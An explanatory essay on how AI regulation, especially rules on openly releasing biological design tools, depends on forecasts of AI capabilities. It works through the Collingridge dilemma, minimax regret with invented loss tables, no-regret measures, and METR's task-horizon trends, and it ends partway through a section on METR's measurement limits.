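# How far AI regulation can avoid depending on forecasts of AI capabilities

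## Why rules for AI run into the problem of prediction

Legislators have to write much of the law on building, releasing and using AI before anyone knows what the systems will be able to do, and some of the rules they could choose are right only if the technology develops in a certain way. The standard example concerns biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for instance, predicts the structures of proteins. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence, can generate new DNA and RNA.

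Suppose a legislator has to decide whether developers may publish such tools openly, letting anyone download a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which let a user run and alter it). Open publication is the right choice if the tools stay research aids, because laboratories everywhere can use and check them at little cost, and a licensing scheme would slow medicine for no gain. But if the tools come to let a small group make a pandemic agent, open publication may be disastrous, and the legislator could not reverse it. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) call the distribution of a released model "effectively irreversible" and want Congress to require binding national standards for who may use which tool.

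In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed three of the bills on AI and biology before Congress, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. Legislators cannot yet determine from the evidence which future to expect. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. They also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. Legislators need to know how many experts see the danger now and how many only expect it, but the 70% figure combines the two groups.

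### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To prevent a technology's harm, a society has to know about the harm and be able to change the technology, and it can rarely do both at once. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

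*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how governments have managed such risks since the 1970s, explains why each half of the dilemma tends to hold. Early on, the effects of a technology are obscure because they depend on which products people will build from it, how widely those products will sell, and what habits will form around them. Later the effects are visible, but firms and users by then have a stake in the technology and resist changes to it. Collingridge had in mind nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

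Publishing a biological design tool shortens this sequence. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they started to clean them up, but they could still do so because regulators could reach the manufacturers and old cars eventually wore out. Nobody can reach every copy of a downloaded file, and files do not wear out. Collingridge's late stage therefore begins on the day of release, when people may know hardly more about the tool's effects than they did a month earlier. A government could still act on other steps, such as the manufacture of synthetic DNA, but it would have lost control of the tool itself.

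Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns ways around it. He advised societies to keep several technical options open to avoid relying on any one, to prefer technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and to manage entrenchment before it sets in. Following this advice requires a more modest kind of foresight, since a legislator has to know which choices would be hard to undo but not which harms will occur.

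History also gives some reason to doubt the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that rich democracies have managed many new technologies rather well, and groups the successes by what made them possible. Sometimes the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with most pollution from combustion. In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers did not fully understand the possible failures, so they added redundant layers of safety. In the early 1970s, when some experts feared that recombinant DNA experiments could release dangerous organisms, scientists halted the work while they assessed the risk, then resumed under new laboratory rules. The article draws only a cautious conclusion from this last case, since luck could also explain the absence of a catastrophe.

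The same article puts artificial intelligence and synthetic biology among the hard cases. Each term covers a loose collection of methods and uses, so the risks are difficult to identify and a rule written for the whole category will cover too much or too little. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic reading seem to apply to biological design tools. Many come out of research laboratories, where funders and small professional networks have real influence, but once a model is on a public website, people outside those networks can use it.

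In AI policy, this dilemma is now usually called the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, used the term for the position of policymakers who must weigh imminent advances without much scientific evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted it a few months later. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, while acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work. The second risk is a useful addition to Collingridge's argument, because laws gain constituencies too, and a bad early rule may prove as hard to remove as a bad technology.

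### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma is distinct from the pacing problem, though writers often conflate them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because early on it would not know what to forbid. Even a perfect understanding of today's technology would not solve the pacing problem, because the technology would have changed by the time the law took effect.

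In the United States, rulemaking is slow partly because of what lawyers call ossification. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes how procedural requirements and legal risk have accumulated until agencies avoid making rules and leave old ones in place when circumstances change. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with obligations that depended on the specific use of an AI system. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators had to add separate duties for models with no specific use before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

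AI capabilities can change a lot in forty months, the time the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. One common measure is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that AI agents can complete on their own. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2025 that this length doubled about every seven months, and by 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.3 months. If the faster rate held, the length would double about nine times in forty months, but whether it will hold is itself a forecast.

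In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on European AI governance, one respondent called the claim that law must lag behind technology an old argument and "not universally true". The panel reached no strong consensus on whether the AI Act's approach would be future-proof. One participant found the Act's definitions too broad and ambiguous, while others saw their breadth as a sign that the law could adapt.

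*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. Regulators can keep rules flexible enough to follow the evidence, or they can try to predict possible futures as early as they can. Flexibility is hard because institutions are slow, and prediction is hard because little is known early on. In practice legislators do some of each, and their rules end up containing forecasts, often unstated.

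### Where a forecast enters a rule

A capability is something a model can do, such as find a flaw in software or correct a laboratory protocol. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas most biological design tools perform a narrow range. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws identify these models by their compute, their cost or their developer's revenue, but an influential 2023 definition, quoted in *Deciding how to respond* (2025), includes a prediction by describing them as "highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities".

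Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (Macgillivray, 2024) gives about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, more than 66 times as much.

A legislator who drafts a rule for AI has at least five decisions to make, and a forecast can enter at each.

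1. Whether to act. Dickinson objects that regulators "must guess at the pace and path of innovation", and would rather leave most of the work to the general law of tort, contract and crime. But restraint involves a guess as well, namely that the harms will be of a kind that courts can put right afterwards. That is reasonable for a chatbot that defames someone. It is much less so for a pandemic.

2. What to cover. A law that applies only above a certain level of training compute assumes that dangerous capabilities come from large training runs. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that substantial gains now come from work on a model after its initial training, and from letting it compute for longer as it answers. A rule tied to training scale alone is therefore likely to be incomplete.

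3. How strict to be. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would sort biological AI tools into tiers, similar to the biosafety levels of laboratories, with tighter conditions of access as the risk rises. To place a tool in a tier, an official has to judge what people could do with it, including what they could do in a few years with better laboratory automation.

4. When to start. OpenAI rated the biological capability of GPT-4.5 as "medium" and that of GPT-5, within six months, as "high". If a legislature had passed a testing duty when GPT-4.5 came out and given developers a year to prepare, the duty would have begun after the change it was meant to catch.

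5. What to do if the rule turns out wrong. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server. Scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company released the code and let eligible non-commercial researchers request the weights. A developer can loosen restrictions that quickly, but it cannot recall weights that it has published for anyone to download. A rule that errs towards restriction thus leaves more room for correction, although the research lost in the meantime is a real cost.

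These decisions require different amounts of foresight. A start date depends on how fast AI progresses, and forecasters disagree widely about that. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A plan for correcting mistakes depends much less on the pace of progress and more on which steps people can reverse.

### Two meanings of "agnostic"

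The difficulty of prediction makes "agnostic" rules for AI appealing, but people use the word in two senses. A rule can be agnostic about technical means, so that it governs an effect or a use whatever technique produces it. Lawyers call this technology neutrality. A rule can also be agnostic about the course of development, so that it remains the right rule whether AI advances quickly, slowly or in an unexpected direction. Only the second kind would free legislators from forecasting.

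Whether a law is neutral about technology is a separate question from whether it depends on forecasts. A law requiring a licence for any software that helps its user modify a virus, whatever the software's design, would be neutral, but it would be justified only if such software becomes dangerous or already is. A law against making non-consensual intimate images with one named type of image generator would address a harm that exists today, so the case for acting would not depend on a forecast about AI. However, the law would not cover the same images made by another method.

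People nonetheless assume that a technology-neutral rule will also be future proof. The European Commission seemed to do so when it proposed the AI Act and said that its definition of an AI system aimed to be as "technology neutral and future proof as possible". *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas to regulate AI capabilities instead of techniques. He has a good reason, since techniques are often dual-use or do not correspond to identifiable harms. But this approach would not by itself make a law future proof, because legislators would still have to choose which capabilities to regulate, and how soon.

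Macgillivray argues that nobody knows whether advanced models will stay expensive and few or become cheap and plentiful, or which capabilities will emerge and when, so policymakers should avoid regulation that "depends on a particular answer". His precedent, however, mostly illustrates neutrality about how to meet a target, rather than about how a technology will develop. In 1975 Congress set fuel-economy standards for cars without knowing whether manufacturers could meet them and without prescribing how. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled by 2022. But somebody still had to decide how demanding the standards should be, which required a view of what engineers could achieve. The standards then stagnated from 1985 to 2011.

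His advice works best for harms that people already suffer, such as wrongful arrests caused by faulty AI systems, because a legislator can act on those without predicting how the technology will develop. The open release of biological design tools is harder. A legislator who permits it is betting that the tools will not become dangerous enough to outweigh their benefits, or that other safeguards will hold if they do, while one who forbids it is betting that the danger will justify giving up the research. Leaving the decision to developers doesn't avoid the bet, because some of them will release their tools.

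## What it means for a rule not to depend on forecasts

A rule is forecast-independent if it would be the right choice whatever probabilities a legislator gave to the possible futures of AI. One legislator might be certain that biological design tools will stay harmless, and another that they will become dangerous. To be right for both, a rule has to be the best one available in each of those futures. Few rules meet this standard, and people who recommend a policy because it does not rely on predictions often mean something weaker.

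### Three strengths of independence

A rule fully avoids depending on forecasts only if it dominates its alternatives, meaning that none of them would do better in any future. A rule's expected loss is the average of its losses across possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is. A rule with the lowest loss in every future therefore has the lowest expected loss, whatever the probabilities.

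Robustness asks for less. A robust policy does acceptably in every future considered, though it may be best in none. Analysts often measure this by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

regret of a rule in a future = loss under that rule − smallest loss under any available rule

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a decision rule now known as minimax regret. The decision maker finds the worst regret each option could lead to, then picks the option whose worst regret is smallest. The procedure uses no probabilities, which explains its appeal to people who distrust forecasts.

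Conditionality means that the rule changes with what people observe. Legislators decide in advance how to respond to each possible future, then wait to see which one occurs. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the reductions from becoming too expensive. A conditional rule can have low regret in very different futures if someone notices in time which one is occurring.

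Much of this thinking comes from research on decisions under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on how likely the possible futures are. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND, an American research institute, and described it in the 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer to generate a large and varied set of plausible futures. They test each candidate policy in these futures and calculate its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best candidate. They then search for futures in which a promising policy fails badly and revise the policy, often by adding conditions under which it would change. The result should be a policy with small regret across a wide range of futures, and a description of the futures in which it would still do badly.

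The method's developers sometimes describe it as a replacement for prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) titled their summary *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, and Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Analysts who use the method can do without a single best estimate of the future. But they still need a list of plausible futures, and a small example shows how much their results depend on it.

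### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a legislator can allow the open release of a biological design tool, ban it, or require managed access, which limits the tool to vetted users under conditions that get stricter as the risk rises. The losses combine the research a rule prevents, the cost of complying with it, and the harm from misuse.

| Rule | Loss if tools stay harmless | Loss if tools become dangerous | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Worst regret |
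|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 100 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Managed access | 2 | 25 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Ban | 12 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

No rule dominates, because open release is best in the harmless future and worst in the dangerous one. If the chance of danger is p, the expected losses are 100p for open release, 2 + 23p for managed access and 12 + 3p for a ban. Open release and managed access have equal expected losses when p is about 2.6%, and managed access and a ban have equal expected losses when p is 50%. The legislator should therefore choose open release if p is below about 2.6%, managed access if it is between about 2.6% and 50%, and a ban if it is higher.

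The middle range is wide enough that two legislators who put the chance of danger at 5% and 40% should still vote for the same rule. RAND recommends using probabilities in roughly this way, by asking how much they would have to change to alter the conclusion. Using probabilities this way could help with a problem that Mengesha (2026) describes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. He argues that policymakers who insist on agreeing on a forecast before they act either reach gridlock or become overconfident in a plan that fails when the forecast turns out wrong.

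A wide range does not always help, though. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually as electricity did, argue that probabilities of AI risk have no proper foundation. Insurers can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI risk have neither. As a result, their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A legislator who hears 0.1% from one expert and 10% from another still doesn't know whether to choose open release or managed access.

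Minimax regret does not require the legislator to estimate the chance of danger, but its choice depends on which futures the committee considers. Here it picks managed access, whose worst regret is only 10. Suppose someone on the committee proposes a third, catastrophic future, in which the losses are 1000 under open release, 250 under managed access and 150 under a ban. The regrets in that future are 850, 100 and 0, and minimax regret now picks the ban. If the committee instead decides that talk of danger is speculative and considers only the harmless future, minimax regret picks open release.

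| Futures considered | Worst regret, open release | Worst regret, managed access | Worst regret, ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0 | 2 | 12 | Open release |
| Harmless and dangerous | 85 | 10 | 12 | Managed access |
| Harmless, dangerous and catastrophic | 850 | 100 | 12 | Ban |

The legislator can therefore arrive at any of the three rules without stating a probability. But choosing which futures to consider is still a prediction, and a fairly crude one, because each future is either included with full influence or given none.

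The added future could be less extreme than this one. If each loss in it were just over 1.2 times the loss in the dangerous future, the worst regret of managed access would exceed 12 and minimax regret would select the ban. The added future could also be very unlikely. If the dangerous future has a 5% chance and the catastrophic one a 0.1% chance, managed access has an expected loss of about 3.4 and the ban about 12.3, but minimax regret still selects the ban.

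### Choosing the list of futures

RAND reports that Savage listed several faults in his own rule, including that it can be too sensitive to unlikely events with very large consequences. He also saw that it could be undemocratic, because a view counts equally however many people hold it. On a legislative committee, one member who adds a catastrophic future to the list could outweigh everybody else. He recommended the rule only as a practical aid for groups that are vague about probabilities, and only where everyone agrees that some option's largest loss would be acceptably small. The open release of a tool that might help someone start a pandemic fits that condition poorly.

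RAND points out that a set of every imaginable future would support no useful arguments about policy, since every policy fails in some of them. A set of only three or four scenarios is arbitrary and will inevitably leave out futures that matter. RAND therefore admits any future that current information cannot rule out, and includes doubtful ones at first because analysts can remove them later. This is sensible for finding a policy's weaknesses, but under minimax regret a single doubtful future can decide the result.

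For this reason RAND does not apply Savage's rule mechanically. Its analysts look for policies with small regret over most of the range, then ask decision makers to judge the futures in which those policies fail. Choosing a policy means treating some futures as unimportant, and RAND wants decision makers to know which ones. In the example, a legislator who thinks there is a 5% chance of the dangerous future should prefer managed access to a ban as long as the chance of the catastrophic one is below about 8%. Deciding whether that chance is above or below 8% is still forecasting, but it is easier than estimating the exact figure.

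Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans for how they would respond to a set of scenarios. An independent technical panel with rotating members would select the scenarios. This seems better than leaving the selection to whoever drafts a bill, since other people could see and dispute the list. But the panel members would still be predicting whenever they included one scenario and left out another.

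Regret also depends on which rules the legislator compares. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, call this "menu-dependent". Suppose the legislator adds a fourth option, a ban combined with expensive policing of laboratories, to the original two-future table. Its loss is 30 if the tools stay harmless and 10 if they become dangerous. Its worst regret is 30, so a legislator using minimax regret would not choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the dangerous future from 15 to 10, which raises the worst regret of managed access from 10 to 15 and leaves that of the ban at 12. The legislator would now choose the ban over managed access, although nothing about the tools or either of these two rules has changed.

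Halpern and Leung add that when people make a series of decisions, it is unclear whether options they have already given up should still count when measuring regret. If a legislature reviewed its policy five years after allowing open release, its members would have to decide whether to measure their regret against a ban that is no longer possible.

Estimating the losses also involves judgement. Two people could agree on every fact about a future and still score it differently if one cares mainly about faster medicine and the other about preventing pandemics, so RAND calculates regret separately for different sets of values. Preferring robustness is also a value judgement. RAND observes that an entrepreneur pursuing great wealth may care most about the few futures that offer huge gains, and would see little merit in a policy that merely avoids disaster.

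A conditional rule might seem to avoid depending on a forecast. Suppose the law required each tool to be tested before publication, allowed open release of those that passed, and banned those that failed. Ignoring the cost of testing, a perfect test would reduce the loss to 0 in the harmless future and 15 in the dangerous one. No other rule in the original table does better in either future, so the conditional rule would dominate. With an imperfect test, the rule would beat managed access in both futures only if the test had less than about a 12% chance of passing a dangerous tool and less than about a 17% chance of failing a harmless one.

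The legislator would have to predict how well the test works, including on abilities that users might add after release, but would no longer have to predict what the tools will do. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage the credibility of a trigger (the result or event that brings a conditional rule into force) and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

### Whether full independence is possible

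The example suggests a general argument that no AI rule can be fully independent of forecasts.

1. Rules cost different amounts in different futures.
2. No available rule is best in all of them.
3. So the choice among rules rests on how much weight each future gets, or on which futures the legislator considers at all.

The claim about losses is hard to dispute for rules that restrict or permit a technology, and if anything it is too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can be sure even of the direction of some effects, because limiting powerful AI to a few companies might increase the risk of catastrophe by creating single points of failure. If they are right, a legislator who fills in a table of losses is already forecasting before estimating any probabilities.

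The claim that no available rule is best in every future is harder to defend, because some measures, called no-regret measures, seem worthwhile in every future considered. Narayanan and Kapoor list many in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some strengthen society in general, such as support for a free press. Others build knowledge and skill, such as research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers. Their list also includes early warning systems, the reporting of adverse events and legal protection for whistleblowers.

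People with very different expectations about AI support some of the same policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both groups support transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical capacity in government. They describe many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world". Their agreement is probably the best evidence that some AI policy can avoid depending on forecasts, because they disagree about nearly everything beyond the next few years.

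A no-regret measure has to be better than doing nothing in every future, but it need not be the best response in any of them. Suppose that a duty to report safety incidents lowered every loss in the original table by 1. A legislator should adopt it at any probability of danger, so the decision to require reporting does not depend on forecasts. But the gaps between the three release rules would stay the same, as would the thresholds of 2.6% and 50%. The reporting duty would therefore not settle the choice between open release, managed access and a ban.

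Narayanan and Kapoor put the open release of models outside the list of no-regret measures, in a separate category for policies that will help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously while staying ready to change course. That is reasonable for a subsidy or a competition rule, which a government can withdraw, but much less so for model weights, which cannot be recalled once published.

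The agreement between the two groups also rests partly on shared predictions. Both expected that most existing benchmarks would soon saturate, that powerful general AI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. Someone who expected AI to have little effect might object to paying for a new evaluation agency. The *Common Ground* essay also calls for ways to find out as early as possible which of the two futures is approaching. This would be less urgent if the groups' policies were best in both.

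How much of a no-regret measure a government should adopt can depend on forecasts, even when whether to adopt it does not. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build up their capacity to regulate AI while avoiding heavy regulation for now. They admit that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off, but they still recommend almost unlimited spending because they think even a 5% chance of helping with such an important technology would justify the cost. If that chance were much lower, or the technology less important, a government might still want a small office of experts but not an almost unlimited budget.

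The claim also depends on the word "available", because governments can sometimes change what is available. If 2 and 12 in the original table are the losses caused by managed access and a ban themselves, the rest of each loss in the dangerous future is harm from misuse. Suppose other defences reduced that harm to a fortieth. The losses in the dangerous future would then be 2.5 for open release, about 2.6 for managed access and about 12.1 for a ban, so open release would be best in both futures. This is logically possible, but the defences would have to be remarkably effective, and someone would have to predict that they will work.

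Another objection is that legislators should not choose by comparing losses at all. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, open release could be right without any estimate of danger, because the case for restricting it does not persuade people who doubt the risk. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, which a comparison of losses leaves out. But evidence can change what people may reasonably reject. If a published tool had clearly helped someone make a pandemic agent, reasonable people could no longer reject the belief that such tools are dangerous. The principle therefore works like a conditional rule triggered by public agreement, and a legislator who adopts it is betting that agreement will come early enough to be useful.

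The impossibility argument therefore holds wherever a legislator has to choose between options that would each be best in some possible future, as seems to be the case with the release of biological design tools. It fails for additions that would improve every policy, such as protecting whistleblowers.

### Permissionless innovation

A rule that ignores forecasts may still be wrong in many futures. Some people argue that if nobody knows what AI will do, the state should by default either leave developers alone until harm appears or stop them until they show that their products are safe. Either default can look independent of forecasts because it gives the same answer whatever forecasters say. In the example, though, a legislator who always allows open release is acting as if the chance of danger were below 2.6%, and one who always bans it is acting as if the chance were above 50%.

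Under the hands-off default, known as permissionless innovation, the government would only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards for AI. Winter and Bullock attribute this position to libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, and argue that it usually depends, at least tacitly, on scepticism about how capable AI will become. They note that someone can believe governments regulated nuclear power far too heavily and still not want private individuals to buy nuclear weapons. Likewise, they argue, almost nobody would support leaving AI entirely to the market if it acquired military uses of comparable importance.

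The charge is persuasive against anyone who wants no new AI law under any circumstances, but less so against a defender who thinks the alternatives are bad. If the only alternative to open release in the example were a ban, open release would be the better choice up to a 12.4% chance of danger instead of 2.6%. The threshold would also be 12.4% if officials ran managed access so badly that its loss in the dangerous future was 90 rather than 25. So a supporter of permissionless innovation can take the danger fairly seriously and still oppose regulation because they have a low opinion of regulators.

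Someone who favours light regulation may also be making a different prediction, that AI will help defenders more than attackers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the normal-technology view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's ability to build resilience. It does not depend on AI spreading slowly through the economy, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. Someone could therefore expect very capable AI and still favour light regulation, but they would still be relying on a forecast about who benefits most.

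Opponents of regulation often reply that it has a record of doing harm however the technology develops. For this to make permissionless innovation dominate, regardless of any forecast about AI, they would need the very strong claim that every available form of regulation does worse than no regulation, even in the dangerous future. In the example, managed access and a ban would each have to produce losses of more than 100 in that future.

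The record does not show that. Winter and Bullock, who have some sympathy for the reply, suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. They also cite the 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, and contrast it with the government's successful hands-off approach to the early internet. In these cases the technology turned out less harmful than people feared, or developed in a direction legislators had not expected. The cases are good evidence that rules built on a mistaken view of a technology can do great damage, but little evidence of what regulation achieves when a technology is as dangerous as its critics believe. The wider range of cases in *Social Control of Technological Risks*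 also includes many successes.

The reply still has some merit, because bad rules tend to last. The loss of 12 from banning a harmless tool may continue for years after everyone has recognised the mistake. This is a reason to raise the estimated loss from regulation, which also raises the probability of danger at which regulation becomes worthwhile. A legislator would still have to judge whether the actual probability exceeds that threshold.

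### The precautionary principle

The strong form of the precautionary principle prohibits any action that might endanger public health or safety unless the people who want to take it can prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. The developer of a general research tool could also hardly provide the required proof. For example, a developer might show that nobody has yet used a biological design tool to make a weapon, but could not prove that nobody ever will. In practice, the strong principle would therefore produce a ban, which implicitly relies on a forecast that the lost research is worth less than the harm avoided. A ban can also endanger public health if it delays a vaccine, so a legislator who applied the principle consistently would have to prohibit the ban too.

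Weaker forms avoid this by weighing the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to regulate. The European Union endorses a version of this kind, and Winter and Bullock note that the code of practice for general-purpose models under the AI Act invokes it. This version is far more defensible, but it no longer avoids prediction, because an official cannot make the comparison without some view of how likely the harm is.

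Another version applies only to catastrophes. Its supporters argue that if a possible loss is infinite, as some would describe human extinction, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. This resembles minimax regret when the catastrophic future is among those considered, and it has a similar weakness. If a ban reduces the chance of extinction without removing it, the expected loss is infinite with or without the ban, so comparing expected losses doesn't favor either option.

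Winter and Bullock also raise two practical difficulties. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall risk, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. And powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Restricting biological design tools, for example, could prevent some outbreaks of engineered pathogens, but it could also allow outbreaks by slowing down vaccines and treatments. Which effect would be larger depends on what the tools will be able to do, and for whom.

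## How well AI capabilities have been predicted

A legislator choosing between open release, managed access and a ban has to forecast, so it matters which kinds of forecast have been reliable. For biological design tools, a legislator might want to know whether a tool could ever help an amateur make a dangerous virus, when that would happen, how fast the tools are improving, which abilities would appear first, and how much harm would follow. Forecasters have done better on some of these questions than on others. Most forecasts that anyone has checked concern general-purpose models rather than biological tools.

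### How fast capabilities grow

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's measure of task length, known as the time horizon, which it reports for success rates of 50% and 80%. The method is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models. METR uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it hires professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

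chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone. It depends heavily on the success rate chosen. At a 50% success rate, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80%, it was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

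METR's original seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure. The estimate covers the 50% horizons of the best models since 2019, and the paper noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The fitted doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. The 131-day figure is the 4.3 months that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite. Newsroom America's later account of METR's work, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months.

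| Data behind the estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | about 7 months | about 11-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 290-fold |
| Later reading | about 4 months | 64-fold |

A legislator whose bill will take two years to come into force could therefore expect horizons to grow 11-fold or almost 300-fold in that time, depending mainly on which models the analyst includes. Recent models are probably a better guide to how developers work now, but a shorter period contains fewer models, so a few unusual releases can change the result.

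The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so it does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

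A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legislator who extrapolates from the period when horizons were rising through the 2-to-30-minute range may expect too much progress in the next few years.

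It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A legislator therefore cannot use the software trend to predict what an AI system will be able to do in biology in a given year.

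Even within software and AI research, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people nonetheless share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the graph with records of how AI companies use their own agents. By his estimate, agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

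Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than projected, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the horizon at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam's slower growth is for the horizon at an 80% success rate. Which success rate matters depends on the rule. An attacker who can easily retry may be satisfied with an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time, while a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a much higher rate.

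### Why METR distrusts its newest values

Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but the best models now fail few of its tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR has often had to guess how long those would take a human.

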